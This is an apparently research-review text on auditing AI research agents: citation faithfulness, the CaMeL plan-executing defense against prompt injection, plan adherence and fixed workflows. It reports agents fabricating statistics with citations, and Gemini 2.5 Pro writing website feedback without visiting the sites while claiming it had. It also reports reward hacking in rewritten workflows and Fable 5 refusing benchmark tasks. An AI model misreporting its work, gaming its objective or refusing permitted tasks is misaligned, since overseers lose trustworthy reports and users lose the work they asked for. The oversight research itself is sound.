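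A well-written report can still have poor citations. In *DREAM* (2026), an open research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 out of 100 for covering the key information but 5 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied a claim to a source. Hirsch and colleagues examined another agent, TrajectoryKit, which wrote reports of competitive quality but had a citation recall of 7.1%. It often cited sources for statistics it had invented.

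Hirsch and colleagues looked for the source of errors by comparing the output of each component of an agent with its inputs and tracing errors back from the final report. In AI-Q, 71% of sampled sentences from the researcher components contained mistakes, compared with 31% from the orchestrator, yet the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors that reached the reader. Most of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and about three in ten were claims that its inputs didn't support. Extracts from single documents were wrong less than 4% of the time. When the orchestrator received those extracts instead of the researcher components' notes, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, again with no clear change in report quality.

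### Claims that lose their qualifications

A report's conclusion can overstate the evidence even when every citation leads to a relevant page. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. In one of their examples, a report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of institutions holding very different data, but the sources showed that the technique reduced the problem without removing it.

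To measure smoothing, they extracted each report's main conclusions and searched the documents it cited for evidence on both sides. One model looked for support, and another looked for limits and counterexamples. A judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, counting 3 or more as materially overstated and 4 or more as severely so. On a benchmark of questions about AI research, the shares were:

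| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a sample, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement. The gap between the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini is probably too large for the judge's errors to explain.

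One cause is that the agents rarely opened the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters for Luna and are likely to omit limitations that a paper discusses later. An auditor could see this immediately from the log of opened pages, but not from the finished report.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the models the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. Material overstatement fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. The more careful reports were 30% to 40% longer, so they take users more time to read.

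Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, found a similar benefit for a small model running on a laptop. When the model received 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%. Chaganti reports about 235 extra output tokens per report, but this excludes the input, which grows by perhaps 275 tokens per source. The model cited about 40% of the relevant papers at either setting, because its search missed most of the others.

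An agent's choice of what to read can bias its report even when each claim is careful. An agent that finds supporting studies first may search for similar ones and stop before it meets the opposing evidence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave agents the same medical studies in different orders and scored each study from −1 to 1 by the conclusion it favored. Putting supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the agents read by 0.24. A statistical correction reduced the difference to 0.15, but it requires a fixed pool of candidate documents and the probability, at each step, that the agent would open each document or stop searching. Even a list of the pages an agent read, which is more than most outsiders receive, doesn't contain those probabilities.

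### The planting experiment

None of these checks establishes whether the model relied on the page it cited. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a real search question from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
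3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

Two or three words without context don't support a claim. If the citation follows them, it probably reflects word matching rather than the source of the model's answer.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase afterwards |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
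| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation in one condition, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also covers only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. As a share of all cases, it would be about 36% to 40%. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage alongside the right one rather than in its place. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added words don't change how the model produces its answer, which they couldn't confirm without examining its internals.

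### A reproduction with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although it still had the article about Ledger.

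The original study had not measured how often a model would cite the chosen passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan subtract that rate:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

The control rate is zero for a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model would repeat its original answer because it always picked the most likely next word. For random passages, the control rate was 0.2%. Passages already cited elsewhere in the answer show why the control is needed. Counting any citation of these passages gives a planted rate of 79% to 90%, but the control rate is 100%. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

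They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same base model by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. The rates for uncited passages were:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
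| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the base model's rate on the Wikipedia questions as roughly one citation in seven, though the rate across the three datasets is closer to one in eight. The missing control can't explain why the rate is so far below 57%, because the control rate in this condition is zero. The different model, the one-citation rule, the choice of planted words and the decision to count every case could all have contributed.

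Khan and Bhuyan found that training search agents for correct answers didn't make their citations more faithful. Of the twelve differences from the base model, the only statistically significant one was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. The result makes sense because the rewards never depended on which passage an agent cited. But Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might cite differently when they choose what to read. They also didn't test a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning.

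Khan and Bhuyan offer a competing explanation for the moved citations. The planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages may just be following instructions. They didn't check flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation applied.

The test can also miss unfaithful citations. If a model names the actor who played the Joker from its training and then matches the name to the right article, the citation is post-rationalized, even if no planted phrase can change it. The rate therefore measures how easily a planted phrase can redirect citations, and the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower. A more direct test would change the fact in the cited passage and check whether the answer changes, as with the edited revenue figure for Harrow Foods. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition that faithful citations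 should meet, but they didn't test it.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model received either a document with the answer or an irrelevant one, and instructions to cite only a relevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. For each run, they measured the model's preference $D$ for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. The effect of a patch is

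$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}},$$

so a score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as matching the document, and later layers carried that mark forward. Changing the internal values at that one word could restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss would have expected it to be among them if the citation depended on the model having used the document to find the answer.

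Name matching would explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes. They studied one small model with one document and one-fact questions.

Strengthening the model components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. A developer could therefore make a system cite more often without making it rely more on its sources, and an outsider who counted citations would see only an improvement.

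### Checking a report claim by claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should make each claim auditable separately. Provenance records in data analysis already track code and datasets, but they don't normally record which evidence supports which conclusion. Under the proposal, an agent would build a graph as it works, linking each claim through recorded reasoning steps to specific passages and marking whether each passage supports or contradicts it. Four measures would then describe how auditable the report is:

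$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a complete path to sources}}{\text{all claims}}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}},$$

$$\text{transparency} = \frac{\text{conflicts between sources that the report discloses}}{\text{all conflicts between sources}}, \qquad \text{effort} = \text{average minutes an expert needs per claim}.$$

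The coverage metric would expose uncited claims, and the transparency metric would penalize some of the smoothing that Singha Roy and colleagues found. None of the four metrics tests whether the model relied on the graph's reasoning to reach its answer. The model writes the reasoning steps in the graph, so it could choose an answer first and then build a graph that scores perfectly. The graph also wouldn't reveal a conflict with a study that the agent never retrieved.

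Rasheed and colleagues expect the graphs to save more work than they add, because automated checks would take milliseconds per claim and would prevent errors that are much harder to fix later. They haven't measured this on a working system. They also require that verifying a report take far less effort than generating it. An agent can write a report in minutes, so no human check could literally meet that standard. It would be fairer to compare checking time with the time a person would need to research the question from scratch.

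Hirsch and colleagues' annotation work gives a rough idea of how much time and money human checking takes. Their graduate-student annotators were paid $35 an hour and took about ten minutes per sentence. At that rate, checking the 111 supported citations in an average Gemini report on *DeepResearch Bench* would take 18.5 hours and cost about $650. The annotators had to choose among several types of error, so simply comparing each sentence with its source should be quicker. Singha Roy and colleagues found about seven main conclusions per report. Checking only those would take just over an hour at the same pace, though each may rest on several documents and so take longer. Automated checking is cheaper, but Hirsch and colleagues' automated method matched the human verdict on only 76% of sentences.

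## Agents that commit to a plan before acting

An agent's plan shows what it intends to do. Because the agent writes the plan before acting, an auditor can compare it with what the agent then does.

In many agents, the plan is ordinary text in the model's context. The model may follow it, revise it or ignore it. In others, separate software runs the plan as a program, and the agent can take only the actions that the program contains. If $u$ is the user's request, $p$ the plan, $a_{<t}$ the earlier actions and $r_{<t}$ what the tools have returned so far, the next action is

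$$\text{text plan:}\quad a_t \sim M(a_t \mid u, p, a_{<t}, r_{<t}), \qquad\qquad \text{executed plan:}\quad a_t = p(r_{<t}).$$

When a plan is only text, the model $M$ still chooses each action as it goes, and the plan is just one influence on the choice. A plan executed as a program limits the system to actions the plan already provides for, and returned results only determine which of those it takes. People can write such a program in advance for a whole class of requests, as in fixed workflows, or a model can write a new one for each request.

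### How CaMeL works

The main example of an executed plan is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 so that the text an agent reads could not change what the agent does. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. It never sees what the tools return.
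- A reading model processes outside data, such as emails and web pages, and returns values such as a summary or a date. It can't call tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and tracks which sources each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against any rules in force, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who may not see it.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a person could inspect or approve such a plan before anything runs. Planning before acting also has uses outside security. In *CamAgent* (2026), a model plans a sequence of tool calls for analyzing wildlife-camera images, and local software checks the calls before running any of them. The software can reject a call but never rewrites the plan.

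### One request from plan to answer

Peters-Gill and colleagues print the full record of a request about industrial equipment. The user wants a list of the sensors on a cooling machine, Chiller 6, that could be relevant to an overheating compressor. The request ran on their multi-agent version of CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent hands work to sub-agents that each write their own program. Claude Fable 5 did all the planning and reading. The coordinator's program had five steps:

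1. Ask a sub-agent with access to equipment data for the names of all the sensors on Chiller 6.
2. Pass the reply to a second sub-agent, which has tools for looking up equipment failures, and ask which sensors matter for compressor overheating.
3. If the second sub-agent reports an error, ask it again without the list.
4. Have the reading model write an answer from the replies.
5. Check that the answer names specific sensors and rests on those replies.

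The first sub-agent found 12 sensors. The second looked up the ways chillers fail and called a tool that rates each sensor's relevance. The final answer listed 10 sensors.

The second sub-agent received the sensor list as a variable that its planning model couldn't read. The multi-agent version's interpreter enforces this by blocking any sub-agent instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the contents of the list should not have influenced which program the second sub-agent wrote.

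The planner wrote that program without seeing the data. The variable could have held a neat list or a paragraph, so the program had code for both, plus a second attempt in case the rating tool rejected the format. The variable turned out to hold a written reply with a numbered list in it.

### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks involving email, workplace chat, banking and travel. *AutoDojo* (2026) used three of the benchmark's four task groups and found that CaMeL reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 66.7% to 26.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.2% to 28.1%. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all 97 tasks and reports that CaMeL completed 29, while the paper's own system, which lets the model choose tool calls one at a time, completed 59. That comparison required adapting CaMeL's code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

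Some of the loss comes from the rules on data, not the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 66.7% of runs with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by more than 20 points, but the rate fell similarly with MiMo-v2.5, from 70.8% to 37.5%. The rules block some legitimate requests, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file.

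Garby and colleagues' own system, Randori, keeps its rules enabled but lets the planner mark particular outside values as acceptable. It succeeded in 75% of runs with GPT-5.2. Removing this option lowered the success rate from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Each exception appears in the program, so an auditor can find it and ask whether it was justified.

Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off all optional rules, so their results come closer to showing how much the plan itself reduces capability. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, the industrial benchmark that includes the Chiller 6 request, after removing 29 that nobody could complete as written. They also built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools for AgentDojo's 97 tasks among several sub-agents.

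| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, multi-agent CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, multi-agent CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

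Fable 5 refused many of the MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it recognized them as part of a security benchmark. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the loss on AssetOpsBench came from ordinary CaMeL. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 points on average, and adding the restriction on instructions between agents lowered it by another 3.2.

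Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the cost tends to fall as models improve, and the much larger losses of older models support this. They also conclude that the cost is modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5's failure rate on MultiAgentDojo rose from 13.4% to 34.0%, and Fable 5's on AssetOpsBench rose from 11.6% to 32.1%. Both rates rose to at least two and a half times their earlier level, which a company using these agents would probably not consider modest.

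CaMeL can also fail completely on open-ended work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents that handled shopping, GitHub projects and daily errands, because its planner couldn't turn the tasks into a complete program. In *AgentDyn* (2026), which covers the same three areas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of tasks without restrictions like CaMeL's.

### Programs for results the planner has not seen

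Suppose a planner has to write a program that finds a free hour in someone's calendar. It must write the code that extracts the times from the calendar tool's reply before it knows whether that reply will be a table, a list or a sentence. An ordinary agent calls the tool first and adapts to the reply.

The standard tool descriptions in both benchmarks don't specify the format of the replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that reasonable performance required a full specification, so they added one to every tool. All the multi-agent CaMeL scores in the table include the benefit of these specifications. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't report scores without them, so the number of extra tasks completed because of them can't be determined from their work. They consider writing the specifications a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. The specifications would also help an auditor read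 the programs.

Most of the remaining failures happened when the content of a reply changed what the agent should do, and knowing the format doesn't help with that. In the Harrow Foods example, an ordinary agent might see the warehouse sale mentioned in the income statement and open the notes to the accounts. A committed program would open them only if the planner had thought of that beforehand.

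In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The coordinator's program continued with the substitute data. A program that requested Harrow's 2025 accounts and received the 2024 ones could likewise compare the 2024 accounts with themselves and report no change.

A planner can also write a plan that doesn't depend on the data. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback into the program before any tool had opened either site, and praised the first for its "clean design" and informative content. Apart from text planted by the benchmark, that site contained only an email address and a sentence saying whose site it was. The agent then reported that it had visited the sites and sent feedback, and Peters-Gill and colleagues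 describe the task as completed. Anyone who read the program would see that the praise couldn't have depended on the site, but this would be much harder to establish from an ordinary agent's transcript.

Agents seem to do better when they explore before committing to a plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed more of their subgoals when they rewrote their plans after exploring, even though the new plans matched human plans less closely.

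The alternative is to anticipate everything. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner can't see the screen, so it has to write fallbacks for pop-ups, failed clicks and programs that are already open. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of its steps were fallbacks that didn't run, so a person approving such a plan would spend much of their time reviewing steps that are never used.

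Foerster and colleagues report that their design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The 109 tasks were apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in the ordinary way. On first attempts, the figure was 28%. The ordinary agent would probably not have solved all 109 tasks again either, so the real loss is somewhat smaller than the 28% figure suggests.

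### Milder commitments

An agent can commit to a set of tools rather than a full program. In one of AgentDojo's built-in defenses, a model picks the relevant tools from the task description, and the agent then works step by step with only those tools. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) calculates from published logs that a 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 69.7% of tasks with this restriction and 67.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. An auditor learns in advance which tools the agent can use, but not in what order or for what purpose it will use them.

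Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, keep the step-by-step loop and check each piece of code separately. The agent writes a short program, and a compiler rejects it if it could send protected data somewhere that data isn't allowed to go. If the program passes, the agent can see its results, except for protected data, before writing the next one. They found no significant loss in task performance. The compiler's guarantee holds for every possible input, but it covers only what the agent cannot do. Nobody can read the whole course of action beforehand, because the agent writes it one program at a time.

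Much of CaMeL's capability loss therefore seems to come from fixing the sequence of actions before any results are available. An auditor who only needs to rule out certain actions can probably avoid most of that loss.

### How quickly a written plan fades

A text plan leaves the agent free to adapt, but its influence on later actions is uncertain. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had Llama 3.1 70B work through 80 household tasks in a text-based simulation. Before its second action, a message asked the model for a step-by-step plan, which then stayed in its context. They replayed the same actions and results without the request or the plan, and compared the model's internal vectors before each action:

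$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{with plan}},\, h_{\text{without plan}}\big).$$

A contrast of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. It fell from 0.382 to 0.068 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 tasks.

This doesn't establish that the model soon stopped using its plan. Mehta and Datta point out that the two histories also differ in length, word positions and conversational structure. They say that to isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would need to replace the plan with filler of the same length, shuffle it, reword it and remove parts of it. The study includes none of these controls.

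The replayed history also contains the notes the model wrote with each earlier action, which may repeat parts of the plan, so the contrast could shrink even if the model were following its plan closely. For Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, the contrast instead grew over time to about 0.13 in an exploratory test on 15 tasks.

Other results from the study suggest more directly that the plan's text did little to keep the agent on task. The Llama 70B agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0% when it kept just its basic instructions and the four latest messages. Adding the plan to that shortened history gave a success rate of 20.7%. Mehta and Datta have only the totals left from this experiment, so they couldn't calculate how much of the variation was due to chance. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly reinserting the plan changed the number of solved tasks by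 at most one.

### Scoring whether agents keep to their plans

An auditor who has both the plan and the action log can compare them directly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this and found that coding agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated the comparison in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, using language models that each judge one aspect of a run. One model scores the quality of the plan, and another scores only whether the agent followed it. The two scores can differ because an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly.

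The judges were tested on 59 runs of an open research agent in which experts had marked 281 errors. Of these, 65 involved departures from the plan and only 14 involved a poor plan. The experts rated 52 of the 65 departures as high-impact. Someone who reviewed only the plans would have had little chance of finding most of the errors.

The adherence judge caught 89% of the departures, but only 52% of its reports matched an error the experts had marked. The real share of valid reports is probably higher, because the experts missed some errors, but a reviewer would still have to check many false alarms. Jia and colleagues also studied two other agents but couldn't score their adherence, because neither had a plan in its visible record.

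A perfect adherence score shows that an agent's actions match its plan, but not that the plan caused them. An agent that writes "open the accounts, then compare the margins", for example, would probably have done both without the plan.

### Fields that are present and fields that matter

Some agents fill in a form at each step, with fields for the reason, the relevant memory and any objection to acting. Xiao Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested whether such fields are connected to the action or merely present. Every version of the agent used the same form, but in some the fields were random, scrambled or written after the choice. The score averages four measures of how well the final action fits the reported reason ($R$), memory ($M$), objection ($Q$) and description of the agent's own state ($S$):

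$$\text{AFCI} = \tfrac{1}{4}(R + M + Q + S).$$

The intact agent scored higher than all seven control versions on all seven datasets, so an auditor can learn little from a completed form alone. Even for the intact agent, the fit varied from near 1 for objections to about 0.5 for reasons and memories and 0.003 for the agent's own state. The scorer also uses information about how each version produced its fields, which may have widened the gap between the intact agent and the controls. An outside auditor would normally lack this information.

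A second set of experiments removed or replaced the one piece of information that determined which of six permitted actions was correct. Qwen2.5 32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with that information and 3.7% without it. When GPT-5.4-mini received the information from a different case, it followed it 95.8% of the time, even though it was wrong for the case at hand.

Xiao Jia limits the claim to these narrow choices and doesn't argue that the fields reveal the model's internal reasoning. In the GPT-5.4-mini experiment, the decisive field could contain the action's code, so following it required almost no judgment. A simple program that compared the field with the current case and postponed the action if they didn't match reduced errors from 95.8% to 3.3%. As with CaMeL, software outside the model enforced the connection that the text alone could not guarantee.

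### What an executed plan proves

A log records what an agent did in one run. An executed plan also establishes what it could have done, including which tools it could call, in what order and under what conditions. If the Harrow program contains no step that opens the notes to the accounts, the agent can't read them.

The plan doesn't show what the reading model did with the data. For Chiller 6, four of the ten sensors in the final answer had a relevance rating of "Unknown". The reading model listed them under "Potential Relevance" and, in its summary, called their relevance "uncertain but probable". That may be a sensible interpretation of the request, but nothing in the program required it or explains it.

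The reading model's output can also determine which branch the program takes, for example when the program checks whether a pop-up is visible. In AgentDojo plans, 79% of branches depend only on values that the program can test without the reading model. Plans for operating a computer depend much more on the reading model's output, so the program determines less of what the agent does.

The interpreter's record of where values came from also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss an influence when a line of code doesn't run. Suppose a program sets "improved" to yes and changes it to no only if Harrow's margin fell. If the margin rose, the second line doesn't run, and the interpreter records no link between the margin and the answer, even though the margin decided it. The only complete statement of CaMeL's tracking rules is its Python code, which Garby and colleagues consider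 difficult to audit. They wrote Randori in a language with a computer-checked proof that its interpreter does not miss such influences.

The program also does not explain why the planner chose it. As with the Harrow pipeline, an auditor could rerun the planner without the remark about the finance director. CaMeL makes this test easier because its planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. An auditor with access to the planner can therefore generate new programs without running any tools. But the programs can vary a lot between attempts. Foerster and colleagues measured the similarity between plans that a model wrote for the same task, on a scale where identical plans score 1. The average was 0.39 for AgentDojo and 0.04 for operating a computer, so the auditor would need many programs with the remark and many without it.

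## Fixed workflows against agents that choose their own steps

A static workflow is a program whose sequence of steps is fixed before the system runs, with some steps calling a language model. Engineers write it once for a whole class of requests, so an auditor has only one program to read. The usual alternative is an agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared both designs against a single model call on 19 tasks. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, for all 19 tasks and every design.

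The workflows and the loops used the same tools. Some were ordinary Python functions, and others were pseudo-tools, which are called like any other tool but pass only part of the context to another model call. A pseudo-tool that finds figures in a set of accounts might receive the accounts and the names of the figures, but none of the user's remarks. This isolates the step, much as factored decomposition isolates a sub-question.

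### One financial question in three designs

Suppose an analyst asks what share of Harrow Foods' 2025 operating profit came from the warehouse sale. The answer is £9m divided by £45m, or 20%. FinQA, one of the 19 tasks, consists of similar questions about financial tables and the text around them. The three designs might handle this one as follows:

- In the static workflow, software calls a pseudo-tool that finds the two figures, passes them to a Python function that divides them, and returns the result. Every question goes through the same steps.
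- In the agent loop, the model receives the question and descriptions of the same tools. It decides to look up the figures, reads them, decides to divide, and decides when it has finished. It can also repeat a step, skip the calculator or write a tool call that the software can't run.
- In the single call, the model receives the question and the accounts and writes an answer without tools.

An auditor of this workflow knows before the run that the answer will be the quotient of two extracted figures, so the auditor only has to check that they are the right figures. The loop's log may show the same figures and division, but the model writes the final reply and could give a different answer. A workflow loses this advantage if its last step is another model call that can see the accounts.

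Kumar and colleagues' results for three of the tasks, with the cost in dollars per 100 questions in brackets, were:

| Task | Static workflow | Agent loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 75% (0.12) | 32% (0.95) | 62% (0.14) |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 87% (0.64) | 69% (0.65) | 0% (0.22) |
| Penguins in a Table | 63% (0.21) | 72% (0.54) | 93% (0.05) |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% (0.70) | 56% (1.66) | 47% (0.44) |

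The workflow was more accurate than the loop on 12 tasks and less accurate on seven. It was cheaper on all 19.

### Why the capability cost changes sign

On FinQA, the static workflow scored 13 points higher than the single call and cost slightly less. On Penguins in a Table, which asks simple questions about a small table, the workflow scored 30 points lower and cost four times as much.

A workflow gains when it gives a step to something that does it better than the model. Python divides reliably, and the tools in MedAgentBench reach a records system that the model can't open by itself, which explains the single call's score of zero. But every added step is also a chance to go wrong. If a question needs $k$ steps and step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, then

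$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i .$$

If four independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. The Penguins workflow has four pseudo-tools and no ordinary tools, so it splits a question that the model could answer in one call into several calls. The FinQA workflow has four ordinary tools and two pseudo-tools.

Kumar and colleagues didn't report how often each step succeeded, and this explanation doesn't fit every task. The workflow for working out calendar dates has six pseudo-tools and no ordinary tools, yet it scored 84%, compared with 52% for the single call. The workflow may have helped by telling the model how to approach the problem. A carefully written prompt for a single call scored 88% on the same task.

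### Six weeks of tuning by hand

Over about six weeks, each member of the team built and tuned systems for one to three tasks, with most of the effort going into the static workflows. In the main comparison, the loop had the tools that people had designed for the workflow and an automatically generated prompt. The single call had the same prompt but no tools.

The team also hand-tuned single-call prompts, sometimes adding a second call to extract the answer. These prompts averaged 56%, at $0.46 per 100 questions, and beat the static workflow on nine of the 19 tasks. Kumar and colleagues say that two of the tasks, MedAgentBench and a customer-service simulation, are impossible to do well without real tools. Without those two, the workflow averages 63% and the tuned prompts 62%, so the readable steps made almost no difference to average accuracy on the remaining tasks.

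Better tools also helped the loop nearly match the hand-built workflow. Kumar and colleagues had a model derive new pseudo-tools from records of successful runs, which raised the loop's average on eight tasks from 44% to 54%. The workflow averaged 55%, though the loop ran on the older DeepSeek-V3. The loop's cost per 100 questions rose from $1.15 to $11.17, mostly because of one task about basketball contracts, compared with $0.49 for the workflow.

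DeepSeek-V3.1 may have been a poor model to use for the loop. In a separate search for good configurations, every loop that ran on DeepSeek-V3 or V3.1 scored zero, including on FinQA, because the hosted models wrote their tool calls in a format that the agent software treated as ordinary text. The loops in the main comparison scored above zero, so this fault can't have affected all of their runs, but Kumar and colleagues say that tool calls often failed there too. On FinQA, the loop got about half as many questions right as the single call, even though it had the same prompt plus tools. Trouble making tool calls seems a likelier cause than a poor choice of steps.

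Switching models can also remove the workflow's lead over a single call. On murder mysteries, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 68% with the workflow and 52% with a single call. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80% with a single call, though on 50 questions instead of 100.

Kumar and colleagues also let strong models rewrite the workflows. Some of the results were Python programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that never called a language model. One planned multi-city trips with 97% accuracy, compared with 21% for the hand-built workflow. An auditor could repeat every step of such a program exactly, which isn't true of any system that contains a model. But the program ignored the tools that its designers meant it to use, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a kind of reward hacking. Its text-matching rules might also fail on requests with unfamiliar wording.

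### One agent or several

Many workflows assign their steps to separate agents, each with its own instructions. If the agents all run on the same model, one model could instead carry out the whole workflow in a single conversation, receiving each role's instructions in turn. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, tested this. The steps stay the same, but the model doesn't have to process the shared text again for each agent. If $L_t$ is the length of the text visible at step $t$, $\Delta L_t$ is the part added since the previous step and $g_t$ is what the model writes, then

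$$C_{\text{separate}} \propto \sum_t (L_t + g_t), \qquad C_{\text{one conversation}} \propto \sum_t (\Delta L_t + g_t).$$

Xu and colleagues compared running workflows with separate agents and in one conversation, using GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks. Workflows from an existing automated design method averaged 78.9% with separate agents and 77.7% in one conversation, while workflows from their own method averaged 79.0% and 79.4%. Using one conversation cut the estimated cost by 35% for the existing method and 20% for their own, but these estimates treat repeated text as free. When they measured speed on an open model, Qwen-3 8B, one conversation was barely faster for the existing method's workflow and 12% slower for their own.

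Separate agents help an auditor in the same way as factored decomposition, because a stray remark by the user doesn't have to reach every step. Keeping the agents separate barely reduced accuracy here, perhaps because agents in a workflow can pass on more than just a sub-question.

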